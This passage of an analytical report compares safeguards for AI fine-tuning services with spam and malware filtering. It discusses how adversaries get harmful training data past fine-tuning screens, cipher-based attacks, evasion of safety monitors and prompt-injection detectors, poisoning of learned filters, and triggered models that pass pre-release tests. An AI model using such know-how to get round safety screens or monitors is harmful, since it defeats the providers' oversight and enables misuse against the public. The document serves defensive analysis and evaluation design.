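Thomas and colleagues then trained a classifier on the accounts they had bought, using patterns in names and in how the sellers' software filled in the registration form. Twitter used it to suspend an estimated 95% of the accounts that these sellers had registered. Immediately afterwards, the researchers bought another 14,067 accounts, and 90% were already suspended when they arrived. At the median price, a working account therefore cost about $0.40. Two weeks later, 54% of new purchases arrived suspended, and the cost fell to about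 $0.09.

The classifier worked on past registrations, made when sellers did not know what it detected. The partial recovery in two weeks suggests that this advantage can shrink quickly. Thomas and colleagues recommended also checking accounts at registration, so that sellers could not rebuild their stock.

### Spammers' income and their banks

Email spam earned so little per message that a filter could make a campaign unprofitable by raising the cost of delivery even slightly. For *Spamalytics*, Kanich and colleagues (2008) took over part of the Storm botnet and pointed the links in its advertisements to a harmless copy of an online pharmacy. Nearly 350 million messages led to 28 attempted purchases worth about $2,700 in total, or less than $8 per million messages.

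Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, looked for the part of the business that spammers would find hardest to replace. They bought goods advertised in spam and traced the payments. Spammers had plenty of domains and servers, but a handful of banks handled the payments for 95% of the spam-advertised drugs, copied luxury goods and software in the study. McCoy and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, studied what happened when brand owners complained to the card networks about these sellers. Banks closed the sellers' accounts, and sustained complaints seriously disrupted some of the businesses. A new bank account took far more time and money to arrange than a new domain.

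Neither weakness fully applies to fine-tuning. Someone who wants a harmful model needs only one success and can then use the model many times, so adding a few cents to each attempt would stop few such people. The adversary also only has to pay the provider, whereas the spammer had to receive money from the public through a bank. The provider can see each payment, but a payer has more ways to hide than a merchant does. Thomas and colleagues used PayPal, WebMoney and prepaid cards to buy accounts under several identities.

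### What a fine-tuning service can check

A provider can raise the price of an account by asking for proof of identity. Phone verification added at most $1.40 to the price of a Facebook account, so making an attacker lose $200 with each account would require something scarcer, such as company registration documents or a long billing history. OpenAI already sells specialised models for cybersecurity and the life sciences under the label "Trusted Access". A fine-tuning service could likewise reserve its most capable base models for approved customers. These checks slow down small companies and students most, and they don't stop a dishonest employee of an approved customer or someone using a stolen password.

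A refundable deposit would set *L* directly. Honest customers would get the money back after some months without confirmed misuse, and a provider could require a larger deposit for more capable base models. If the provider kept the deposit after every flag, a $200 deposit and a 1% false positive rate would cost honest customers $2 per job on average. Human review of flags would lower this cost.

Linking accounts makes a stock of them a liability. Suppose an adversary holds *m* accounts worth *v* each, and catching one exposes a share *r* of the others. The loss is then

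$$L = v\,\big(1 + r(m-1)\big)$$

An adversary with ten accounts worth $20 each loses $20 per failed attempt if the provider links none of the accounts, and $200 if it links them all. If each attempt costs $5 and the provider detects 56.2% of attempts, linking them all raises the adversary's expected cost per success from $37 to $268.

The value of *r* depends heavily on how careful the adversary is. Twitter sometimes suspended unused accounts because they seemed connected to active spammers. It eventually caught 57% of the unused accounts that Thomas and colleagues bought from sellers on Fiverr, a site for small freelance jobs, but only 5% of those from sellers with their own online shops. A provider can also wrongly link honest customers, since two of them may share an office network, or one agency may manage several clients' accounts and pay for them all with the same card.

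OpenAI lets only recent users of a fine-tuned model submit fine-tuning jobs, which makes its accounts unusually hard to replace. Someone whose account is closed can't regain access by signing up again, and an unused stockpiled account would not qualify. Tessl, a software company, reports that OpenAI told developers it made the change because its newest models reduce the need for fine-tuning, so security does not appear to have been the reason.

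Getting past the screen also gains an adversary less than it used to, because OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their fine-tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. A model that an adversary got past the screen in early December 2026 would run for about six weeks, unless OpenAI agreed to provide dedicated capacity for longer.

### Monitoring across interactions

A provider can also look for repeated attempts in how customers use its models. This is difficult when customers pay for zero data retention, which means the provider deletes prompts and answers after processing them. In August 2026, Anthropic required business customers using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to let it keep data for 30 days, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported.

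That month, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced a different solution, a system called Private Safety Processing. It looks for patterns across related interactions, such as customers repeatedly probing safeguards or coordinating across accounts. Earlier checks under zero retention judged each interaction separately.

Customers keep their content on their own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys they hold. Automated systems scan the content, and when they find a risk, OpenAI learns only its category and severity. The customer receives the full alert, can investigate it, and can send OpenAI evidence for an appeal.

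The same approach could in principle cover fine-tuning. A service could keep an encrypted history of an organisation's uploads, compare each new file with earlier rejected ones, and report only that the organisation seemed to be testing the screen. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention fine-tuning, and OpenAI was then testing the system with a few customers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, outsiders could not assess how the system traces these patterns until OpenAI published its technical paper, planned for September.

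In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, pointed out that no system can detect behaviour over time without remembering something. He described the arrangement as one in which the customer holds the case and the provider holds the alert.

That suits a bank whose employee is misusing a model, because the bank wants to know, but it is less suited to a fine-tuning screen, where the customer may be the adversary. The adversary would learn from the full alerts which behaviour had attracted attention, while OpenAI would have only a category and a severity to weigh against the customer's explanation. A provider could limit this problem by offering zero retention only to organisations it has vetted, and OpenAI already restricts it to eligible customers.

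### The outside option

All of these measures raise the cost of getting past the screen, but an adversary can give up on the service and train a downloadable model instead. Let $V_h$ be the value to the adversary of a harmful version of the hosted model, $V_o$ the value of a harmful version of the best downloadable one, and *K* the cost of training and running the latter. The most that the adversary will pay to get past the screen is

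$$E_{\max} = V_h - V_o + K$$

Suppose the hosted model is worth $5,000 to an adversary, and the downloadable one is worth $4,500 but costs $1,000 to train and run. The adversary will then pay up to $1,500 for the hosted model. A screen with a 95% detection rate and a $200 loss makes a success cost $3,900, which is already enough to deter them, so raising the detection rate to 99% would not increase what they pay.

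Driving attackers away is still useful if they end up with a weaker model or no model. How much weaker their model is depends on the gap between closed and downloadable models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached a downloadable model's score on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

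The gap changes from week to week. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out in early November, and it will keep growing until someone releases a better downloadable model. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Both measures leave out models that companies have not released, but customers cannot fine-tune those.

Open-weight models can lag further behind closed models in particular skills than a general index shows. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best downloadable model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A screen can therefore hinder someone who wants help breaking into computers more than someone who wants fluent scam emails, because a model several months behind may write those emails just as well.

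These comparisons also use the best closed models, which customers often can't fine-tune. The models on OpenAI's fine-tuning price list date from April 2025, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scores as well as a closed model from September 2026. For most purposes, an adversary would now get a better model by downloading one. In the formula, $V_h - V_o$ is then negative, so the adversary will pay less than *K* to get past OpenAI's screen.

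*K* can be large for someone who works alone. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. But some companies fine-tune these models for customers. Tinker added the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 to its list of models in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and Together AI's jobs start at $4 plus hosting. An adversary who lacks the hardware can use one of these services, so a strict screen at one provider can do little more than make them switch to another that screens less.

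## Retraining the filter and measuring it against adaptive opponents

Persistent adversaries keep changing what they upload, and honest customers' data changes too. A provider therefore has to keep updating its classifiers and needs a way to tell whether each update has improved screening.

### The maintenance loop

Sculley, Otey and colleagues (2011), in *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild*, describe how Google kept such a system running for online adverts. It blocked adverts for counterfeit goods, malware and other scams, and its maintenance followed a cycle:

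1. Google collects adverts and the pages they link to. Its models decide the clear cases and leave some uncertain ones for human experts.
2. The experts label those adverts. Google saves a snapshot of each one, because the page behind it may change later.
3. Google retrains its models on the labelled examples, which takes minutes. It converts their scores to probabilities, so that a given score means the same in every version.
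4. Each new version has to pass a test on labelled adverts that Google kept out of the training data. If it fails, Google does not release it.
5. After release, Google watches for sudden changes in the incoming adverts, the scores and the share of adverts blocked.
6. Google regularly asks large groups of ordinary people to rate adverts, in case the experts' judgment differs from that of users.

When a new kind of attack appears, experts can also write a rule by hand and deploy it within minutes. These rules accounted for less than 4% of the system's effect, and Google removed them when they stopped working. A fine-tuning provider could similarly block near-copies of a new attack while it trains a better classifier.

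### Concept drift

Concept drift is a change over time in the inputs that a classifier receives, so that they no longer resemble its training data. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the resulting loss of accuracy, known as time decay, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. They scored malware classifiers by F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged apps that are malware) with the detection rate *d*:

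$$F_1 = \frac{2Pd}{P+d}$$

Researchers often test a malware classifier by splitting their data at random into ten parts, training on nine and testing on the tenth, then repeating this for each part. This means the classifier can learn from apps newer than the ones it is tested on. Malware comes in families of similar programs, so training on even one member of a family can help a classifier recognise the others. In real use, a classifier has no examples from families that do not exist yet.

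| Training and test data | F1 of Drebin | F1 of MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on later apps, test on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The share of malware in the test also affects the score. Suppose a classifier detects 60% of malware and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate apps. Its precision is 77% if one app in ten is malware, but 99.6% if nine in ten are. MaMaDroid's developers reported an F1 of up to 0.99, from a test in which 86% of the apps were malware.

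Pendlebury and colleagues therefore proposed three rules. Every training example should be older than every test example, the malicious and legitimate examples should come from the same period, and the test should contain a realistic share of malware. Without the second rule, a classifier can score well by telling old apps from new ones. Under all three rules, a neural network did best over the two test years, with an average F1 of 0.64, although Drebin beat it in the first few months. MaMaDroid did worst, although it had the best scores in the developers' published results.

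*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, used 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018 and again found that performance could fall by up to half. Drift was less pronounced for Windows programs and PDF files, so the Android results do not show how quickly a fine-tuning screen would lose accuracy. There seems to be no public collection of dated fine-tuning uploads for measuring this.

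A provider can still apply the rules to its own records by training on jobs up to a certain date and testing on later ones. The second rule is easy to break by accident. For example, a classifier trained on attacks published in 2025 and public datasets from 2023 might learn to recognise the style of each year's data.

Retraining on recent attacks doesn't always help with the next one. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) examined a detector built by fine-tuning a language model on known prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a model reads. Fine-tuning greatly reduced false alarms but made the model only slightly better at catching the known attacks. On a new attack designed to evade the detector, the fine-tuned model missed far more than the original, with differences as large as 80% on most tasks.

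### Poisoned training data

An attacker can influence a spam filter that learns from incoming mail by sending it messages. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) tested this on SpamBayes. After about 100 planted messages were added to a training set of 10,000, the retrained filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, enough to make most users give up on it. A more targeted attack could stop a particular legitimate message from reaching the inbox.

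Careful labelling would not have prevented this, because the planted messages were correctly labelled as spam. A limit on length might have helped, because when the planted messages made up 2% of all messages, they contained more than six times as many words as the rest combined.

Nelson and colleagues tested a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. Before a message *Q* enters the training data, the defence trains one small filter with it and one without it, then compares their results on other mail. If $c(T)$ is the number of legitimate messages recognised by a filter trained on the set *T*, the harm done by *Q*, averaged over five random choices of *T*, is

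$$R(Q) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\big[c(T_j)-c(T_j\cup\{Q\})\big]$$

Every message from the broad attacks reduced the filter's correct decisions by at least 6.8 on average, while none of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced them by more than 4.4. A threshold between these values separated the two groups perfectly, though each test used only 20 training messages and 50 test messages. The defence failed against the targeted attack because that attack's effect appears only when the targeted message arrives.

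Some users may already have been doing this by instinct. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Van Gasse (2008) wrote that he did something similar when he chose training messages by hand.

A fine-tuning provider that retrains its classifier on customers' uploads lets adversaries write some of the training data. They could poison the classifier even without meaning to. If the provider labels every job it releases as legitimate, an attack that passes once trains the classifier to pass similar ones. The provider could avoid this by waiting a few months to see how customers use their models before labelling the jobs, but the classifier would then always be trained on old data.

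### Who supplies the labels

Spam filters get many of their labels from recipients, who can recognise an unwanted message and report it with one click. Malware researchers can use the verdicts of dozens of antivirus products. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least four products flagged it and as legitimate if none did. Earlier research had found that these verdicts take about a year to settle.

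The test left out apps that only one to three products flagged, about 13% of the source collection. This probably made it easier than real use. A fine-tuning provider can't leave out similar borderline cases, such as customers who weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

Nobody would report a misused fine-tuned model to the provider, because the customer has the model they wanted and someone who receives a scam email can't tell which model wrote it. Most complaints the provider receives come from customers whose jobs it rejected. These complaints are useful evidence of false positives, but the provider gets no comparable evidence of missed attacks. A provider that judged its updates by the number of complaints would therefore tend to loosen its screen over time.

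Google had a similar problem with adverts, since most advertisers are honest and ordinary users can't always recognise a dishonest one. It first had inexpensive crowdsourced workers label adverts, but their labels were not good enough, so it used specially trained raters instead. More senior experts regularly checked a sample of the raters' labels, and an independent group of experts then checked those results.

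Expert time is expensive, and reviewing adverts at random would have wasted most of it on honest ones. Google's system therefore sorted adverts into groups by risk score, language and whether they were new, and the experts reviewed some from each group. This raised the impact of their work by 50%. Google could still estimate how many bad adverts it missed by giving each group its proper weight. If group *b* contains $N_b$ cases and experts find $m_b$ bad ones among the $n_b$ they review, the estimated total is

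$$\hat M = \sum_b N_b\,\frac{m_b}{n_b}$$

(Google's own method also weighted adverts by how often people saw them.)

Suppose a fine-tuning provider receives 10,000 jobs in a month and rejects the 100 with the highest risk scores. Experts review 50 of the rejected jobs and find 20 malicious ones. They also review 150 of the 9,900 released jobs and find one. Scaling up from these samples gives an estimated 40 malicious jobs among those rejected and 66 among those released, so the screen caught an estimated 38% of the 106 malicious jobs.

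That 38% is very uncertain because it depends on a single case. Finding one malicious job among the 150 reviewed is consistent with anywhere from about 2 to 360 malicious jobs among all released jobs, so the true detection rate could be as low as 10% or above 95%. To measure what its screen misses, the provider would have to review far more released jobs or find better evidence of which ones to review.

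Google also had far more examples to learn from than a fine-tuning service does. It removed 134 million adverts in 2011 and suspended 824,000 advertisers' accounts, according to ClickZ's *Google Removed 134 Million 'Bad' Ads in 2011*. A fine-tuning service probably sees too few confirmed attacks to train a classifier on them alone. It can create more examples by reproducing published attacks, as Egler and colleagues did, but those may differ from what real adversaries upload.

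### When an update changes the verdict

In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer retrained GPT-4.1 mini on an older dataset with the same settings and random seed as before, but the new model failed OpenAI's safety test, which the earlier one had passed. The seed controls the random choices made during training, so the two models should have been similar. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had changed the test.

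The reply announcing a fix, apparently from OpenAI, said that new jobs should work but that the customer might have to wait a day or two before retrying a rejected one. The customer had to train another model and ask in public to learn this.

A provider could find many such errors before release by running the new screen on past jobs that it believes are legitimate. If the new version rejects 10 out of 1,000 jobs that the old one accepted, a person can review all 10. Some may be attacks that the old screen missed. The provider could also publish the date of each change without describing it, so that customers know when a failure might not be their fault.

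Changing the screen can also hinder adversaries, since a file adjusted to pass the old version may fail the new one. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is least practical against detectors that keep changing. But changing the screen only to confuse adversaries would confuse honest customers too.

### What a fair test needs

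A detector can do well against old attacks and fail as soon as someone studies it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers accepted by a leading conference that year. Attacks designed for each defence got past seven of them. A screen should therefore be tested by people who know how it works, preferably not its designers, because designers have less reason to keep trying after their first attempts fail.

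The provider should set the false positive rate before the test and use separate legitimate jobs to choose the threshold. Otherwise it can choose whichever threshold happens to give the best result.

Evaluators should also limit testers' attempts and report how many were used. In a 2021 contest to alter phishing pages so that a detector would miss them, four teams got the maximum score, needing between 320 and 9,982 queries to the detector, according to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*. The organisers' own testers, who knew something about the system, had needed about 5,000. Another entrant made 110,222 queries and scored 3 points out of 70.

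Query counts don't measure how much work the testers did. Among the successful teams, the one that used the fewest queries submitted last, and the one that used 608 submitted first. Test results should therefore also include the hours and money spent.

Evaluators should exclude some types of attack from everything used to build the screen, and report results for each type separately. Suppose a screen catches 90% of attacks of seven types and 10% of an eighth. Its average detection rate across the eight types is 80%, but an adversary who discovers the weakness will use the eighth type every time.

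The legitimate data should include examples likely to cause false alarms. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), which tests filters for text that AI agents store in memory, gives false positives as much prominence as missed attacks. One of its test sets consists of harmless sentences containing words that prompt-injection detectors look for. For a fine-tuning screen, the equivalent might be posts about mental health or crude political tweets, together with a sample of ordinary customers' files.

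Finally, testers should measure how much harm an altered file still does. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that disguised malware has to keep working. Likewise, a training file that passes the screen but leaves the model refusing harmful requests is a failed attack, and counting it as a success would make the screen look worse than it is.

### How the fine-tuning studies compare

Two of the recent studies closest to this standard are Egler and colleagues' test of auditing agents and *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, which monitored models already in use.

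| Condition | Egler and colleagues | Youstra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Testers who know the defence | A few failed attempts by the designers | None |
| Fixed false positive rate | 1%, but with the threshold chosen on the same audits | Results at many different rates |
| Stated budget of attempts | No | No |
| New types of attack | No training on attacks, but the best tools chosen on the same eight | Yes, including whole families of encodings |
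| Legitimate models | Five, some of them deliberately difficult | Six, plus 57 trained on single subjects |
| Harmful effect measured | Yes | Yes |

Egler and colleagues kept the agent's instructions general to avoid suggesting particular attacks. But the 56.2% detection rate, at a 1% false positive rate, is the best result from nine sets of tools compared on the same models, so it would probably be somewhat lower on new models.

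Youstra and colleagues dropped two of their more secure encodings because the fine-tuned model could not produce harmful answers in them. Including those models as attacks would have meant testing the monitor against harmless models, which is why it matters to measure an attack's harmful effect.

Shenoy and colleagues also tested their introspection adapter on a type of attack it had not been trained on. The adapter correctly described the hidden behaviour in 7% to 28% of its individual answers, depending on the model. All nine models were malicious, so the test could not measure a false positive rate.

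*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* better meets the first condition. It tests its defence against four categories of adaptive attack, including changes to the training settings and the training objective. Customers of an ordinary hosted service can change some settings but not the objective, so parts of this test are harder than the attacks a provider would face. Because the defence makes a model harder to corrupt instead of screening data, it affects honest customers through any loss of the model's ability, which the paper measures, rather than through false positives.

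The stress test by Balcells Obeso and colleagues, in which harmful training data eventually passed a safety screen, came closer to a repeated attack. None of these studies meets all six conditions, so their detection rates are weak evidence of how a screen would perform against an adversary who had studied it for a month.

### Simpler methods than researchers assume

Many academic attacks on classifiers use gradients, which show how each small change to an input would affect the result. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents for real attacks of this kind and found none. They then got data from a security company whose phishing detector had been unsure about some 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest,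 the researchers found tricks that attackers had used for decades.

This evidence is limited because an incident database contains only what people notice and report, and the company's data covered pages that were hard for the detector to classify, not those it confidently passed. Still, the evidence fits Wittel and Wu's observation that spammers' attacks were mostly simple.

Apruzzese and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that attackers use whichever working method takes the least money and effort. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars and none counted human effort. A real attacker also has to get past a whole system. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers. The early ones are meant to stop large-scale attacks such as repeated testing, and the system does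 not respond immediately, which makes it harder for attackers to learn from.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case for systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can't see such a detector's gradients, and it isn't designed to answer their queries. Fine-tuning customers can't see the screen's gradients either, but they can get a verdict from it by submitting a job.

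Attackers also don't need gradients to search systematically. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which tests a commercial malware detector, considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one. This takes more attempts than a gradient-based search but requires no knowledge of the model's internals, and software can automate most of it.

A provider should test its screen against both careless and expert adversaries and report the results separately. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a defence that stops only attackers with limited knowledge is still valuable, because such attackers are more common. For a fine-tuning screen, however, one skilled adversary who gets through may matter more than a hundred careless ones who are blocked, especially if the skilled one shares a working file.

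## What the history of spam filtering predicts

Fine-tuning screens are only a few years old, so nobody knows yet how well they hold up over decades. Spam filters have a record from about 2002 to 2026, which shows which tricks spammers gave up, which they kept, and what mail companies did when checking the content of messages was not enough. Almost every figure in that record comes from companies that sell filters or run mail services, and these companies benefit when the threat looks large or their own product looks good.

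### Keyword filters and early tricks

eWeek's *Spam War* named 2003 the year of spam. Only a year earlier, many filters had still relied on keywords, and spammers beat them with commas, spaces and misspellings such as "V!agra". Microsoft had trained its first filter on mail that 20 users sorted by hand, then left it unchanged for many months. Words such as "free" and "money" remained good signs of spam until filters became common enough for spammers to adapt.

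Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, tracked two ways spammers hid words from filters. The first was to write ordinary letters in a code that mail programs turn back into text. This method appeared in 5% of Hotmail's spam in 2003 and had disappeared by 2004, because honest senders hardly ever write that way and Hotmail could look for the code itself. The second was to split words with invisible markup. Spammers could do this in many ways, some of them hard to detect, and its share of spam rose from 7% to 15% over the same period.

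### Bill Gates's forecast

In January 2004, Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told an audience at the World Economic Forum that "two years from now, spam will be solved." CBS News' *Gates* reported that he planned to identify senders rather than get better at analyzing their messages. Senders might have to solve a puzzle that only a person could solve, or their computers might have to solve one that would slow down anyone sending millions of messages. CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target* adds a third idea, a small charge for each email. Microsoft sold mail software and ran Hotmail, so it had an interest in sounding confident.

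Spam's share of email was rising when Bill Gates predicted its end. Datamation's *Gates Predicts Death of Spam* reported that Brightmail, which filtered mail for large internet providers, put spam at about 60% of email, up from 58% in December. Five years later, *Bill Gates' Spam Solution Prediction Rings Hollow* (Prince, 2009) said spam was still a nuisance to companies and consumers. Cluley's *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong* pointed out that Microsoft itself was now reporting that spam made up 97% of all email. Cluley worked for Sophos, a security company that had been giving similar figures.

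Gates was badly wrong about spam traffic but closer to right about what people saw in their inboxes. Digital Trends' *Update on Microsoft's Spam Solution Promise* noted that spam still used huge amounts of bandwidth and storage, but that modern filters had greatly reduced its effect on users. In *The War Against Spam*, Taylor and Fingal (2007) called spam filtering "a success story of real-world machine learning", though they worked at Google and were describing its filter.

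Mail companies later adopted ways to authenticate senders. Charging for email never caught on because it would have worked only if most senders and receivers adopted it, and few had a reason to go first.

### Tricks that died out and tricks that stayed

In 2006, Pu and Webb studied which tricks spammers had abandoned. They ran a large archive of spam through SpamAssassin, a free filter with several hundred tests, most of which check for one feature of spam. In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman report Pu and Webb's results and repeat the study on 169,274 messages that reached South African mail servers between 2003 and 2007.

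| | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Average messages per month | 38,889 | 3,385 |
| Techniques that died out | 48% | 51% |
| Techniques that persisted | 13% | 31% |
| Mixed or highly variable | 39% | 18% |

Both studies found that about half the techniques died out, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks. Irwin and Friedman wrote their own definitions because Pu and Webb had not published their exact ones. Irwin and Friedman's "extinct" group also includes techniques that were always rare, which spammers can't be said to have abandoned.

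*Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010) tested six versions of SpamAssassin, released between 2002 and 2009, on 2.2 million messages that spam traps had collected since 1998. In every version except the newest, the rules introduced with that version matched less spam after its release. The 2007 version was the best of the six for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007, because its developers had built it from spam they had already seen and spammers had since changed their methods.

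Spammers did not all change their methods at the same time. In 2010, the newest version of the filter worked best on 60% of the spam, and older versions worked better on the rest. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers relied on old mailing software or still believed their old methods worked.

A few tricks even spread after filters began to detect them. SpamAssassin started testing for illegal characters in subject lines in 2003, yet spammers used them more in later years and cut back only after 2008. SpamAssassin adds up the scores from many rules, so a message can match one rule and still pass, which may be why some spammers kept using them.

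Guerra and colleagues were not selling a filter, but their data came from spam traps, which collect what spammers send rather than what reaches an inbox. The data therefore can't show whether the persistent tricks still worked. They also cite a smaller study by Sullivan, who concluded from 2,500 messages that spam changes slowly and that its supposed volatility is a myth.

### The rise and fall of image spam

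Spammers also put the whole advertisement in a picture and surrounded it with innocent text, which was all a text filter could read. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, described 2006 as a year distinguished by graphical spam. Mail providers began to match identical pictures, and spammers responded by varying each copy. Slashdot's *Spam Hits 95% of All Email* (2007) quotes a line saying that picture spam promoting stocks had "all but disappeared" by October 2007. That is weak evidence that image spam ended, and its peak is also uncertain.

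*A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2013) examined 5.1 million messages from the same archive that Guerra and colleagues used, and found that image attachments never reached 5% of the spam. A security company has a reason to emphasize a new threat, but the archive is also unreliable for 2006, because one of its trap addresses received so many messages that year, mostly duplicates, that the archive's owner later disabled the address.

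Attackers have since reused the underlying idea. Phishing emails, which try to steal passwords or money, now often carry a QR code that sends the reader's phone to a fake login page. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) counts 18.7 million QR code attacks in March 2026 and 8.3 million in June. Over those months, attackers moved some codes from PDF files to Word documents, a switch Microsoft had seen several times in the past year.

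Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* reports that scammers used calendar invitations heavily in 2019, mostly dropped them for several years and took them up again in 2025. A trick that seems to have disappeared may return, so a mail company takes some risk when it deletes an old filtering rule.

### Spam in 2025 and 2026

Wang and colleagues argued that email spam was changing rather than disappearing. They were partly answering a Kaspersky article that called it a dying business after its share of mail fell to a five-year low in 2012. Kaspersky still counted 44.99% of the world's email as spam in 2025, 2.28 percentage points less than in 2024. Barracuda's *How AI and phishing-as-a-service are changing the email threat landscape* (2026) gives a lower figure, based on 3.1 billion emails from January 2026.

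| Period | Spam as a share of email | Who counted, and what they sell |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2004 | About 60% | Brightmail: filtering for internet providers |
| 2006 | 70–80%, on the Russian internet | Kaspersky: security software |
| Late 2000s | 97% | Microsoft: mail and security software |
| 2025 | 44.99% | Kaspersky |
| January 2026 | About a third, including malicious mail | Barracuda: email security |

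The table shows that spam is still a large share of email more than twenty years after Gates's forecast. It doesn't give a reliable rate of decline, because the companies see different customers' mail and may define spam differently.

Mail providers prefer to publish how much they block. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* puts this at more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware for Gmail, but doesn't explain the calculation. Van Allen (2015), in *Gmail Spam Filter Getting Smarter, Now Blocks 99.9% of Spam*, used the same number for something else, Google's statement that less than 0.1% of the mail in an average inbox was spam. If spam makes up a share *b* of all mail and a share *s* of the inbox, and all legitimate mail arrives, the filter misses a share

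$$m = \frac{s\,(1-b)}{b\,(1-s)}$$

of the spam. With *s* at 0.1%, the filter blocks 99.9% of spam if half of all mail is spam, but 99.99% if nine-tenths is. Either way, Google can count only the missed spam that it later recognises or that users report.

Language models now write much of this spam. Researchers at Columbia, the University of Chicago and Barracuda estimated that AI wrote 51% of spam in April 2025, according to Columbia Engineering. For business email compromise, in which the sender poses as a boss or colleague, the estimate was about 14%. The researchers sensibly calibrated their AI detectors on mail from before ChatGPT, but they studied only malicious mail that Barracuda had already caught. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 82% for phishing emails, which comes from KnowBe4, a company that trains employees to recognise phishing. The 51% and 82% figures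 cover different kinds of mail, so they do not directly contradict each other.

According to the Columbia study's lead author, attackers mainly used AI to correct their writing rather than to change their strategy, but that may not last. In an experiment with 7,700 people, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* found that emails that a model had tailored to each recipient got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. The generic emails got similarly few clicks whether people or models had written them, so the gain came from the personal details. Tailoring emails used to take a person's time, but a model can now do it for very little money.

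### Where fine-tuning differs from email

Sending in volume exposes spammers to filters that detect repetition, but spammers can also easily offset a better filter by sending more. A manager at Sendmail, a mail software company, explained in InformationWeek's *Our Take* that a filter that lets 10% of spam through will deliver twice as much when spammers send twice as much. A fine-tuning adversary may need only one success, which favours the adversary because the provider has few attempts to learn from.

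A missed malicious fine-tuning job also does more harm than a missed spam email, which favours the adversary. Google reports that Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. If that is 99.9% of all spam, about 10,000 a minute get through. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* gives Gmail's user count as 2.5 billion, so each person would receive about two a year, which most would delete. If a fine-tuning service missed one malicious job in a thousand, each miss would give the adversary a model to use every day.

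Targeted phishing is a closer comparison than bulk spam, because one reply can cost a company a lot of money. In June 2026, Microsoft saw a campaign send fraudulent requests for payroll changes and customers' payment records to more than 67,000 people in under three hours. The messages contained no malicious link or attachment for a filter to find.

A fine-tuning provider has an important advantage over an email service because it can decide who may submit a job, how much they must pay and how long they must wait. Email has to stay open to strangers, since a shop or a hospital can't refuse every new sender. Gates's plan for charging senders needed the rest of the industry to agree first, but a fine-tuning provider can act alone. Email companies had more success with economic measures when they used them to stop people from sending spam through their own services, where they had similar control.

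The provider can also test the trained model before releasing it and monitor how the customer uses it. This gives it another advantage over a mail filter, which has to judge a message without seeing what the recipient will do. But a model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a trigger can pass the test, and a customer's privacy terms can limit the monitoring.

However, two differences from spam filtering favour the adversary. Legitimate uploads probably vary more than legitimate mail, and fine-tuning providers lack the reports that mail filters get from recipients.

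The adversary's advantages mostly make uploaded files harder to judge, while the provider's advantages come from controlling access and examining the model. Content checks should therefore work less well for fine-tuning than they did for email, and account rules should work better. The predictions below cover the period through the end of 2029.

### Evasion of content checks will continue

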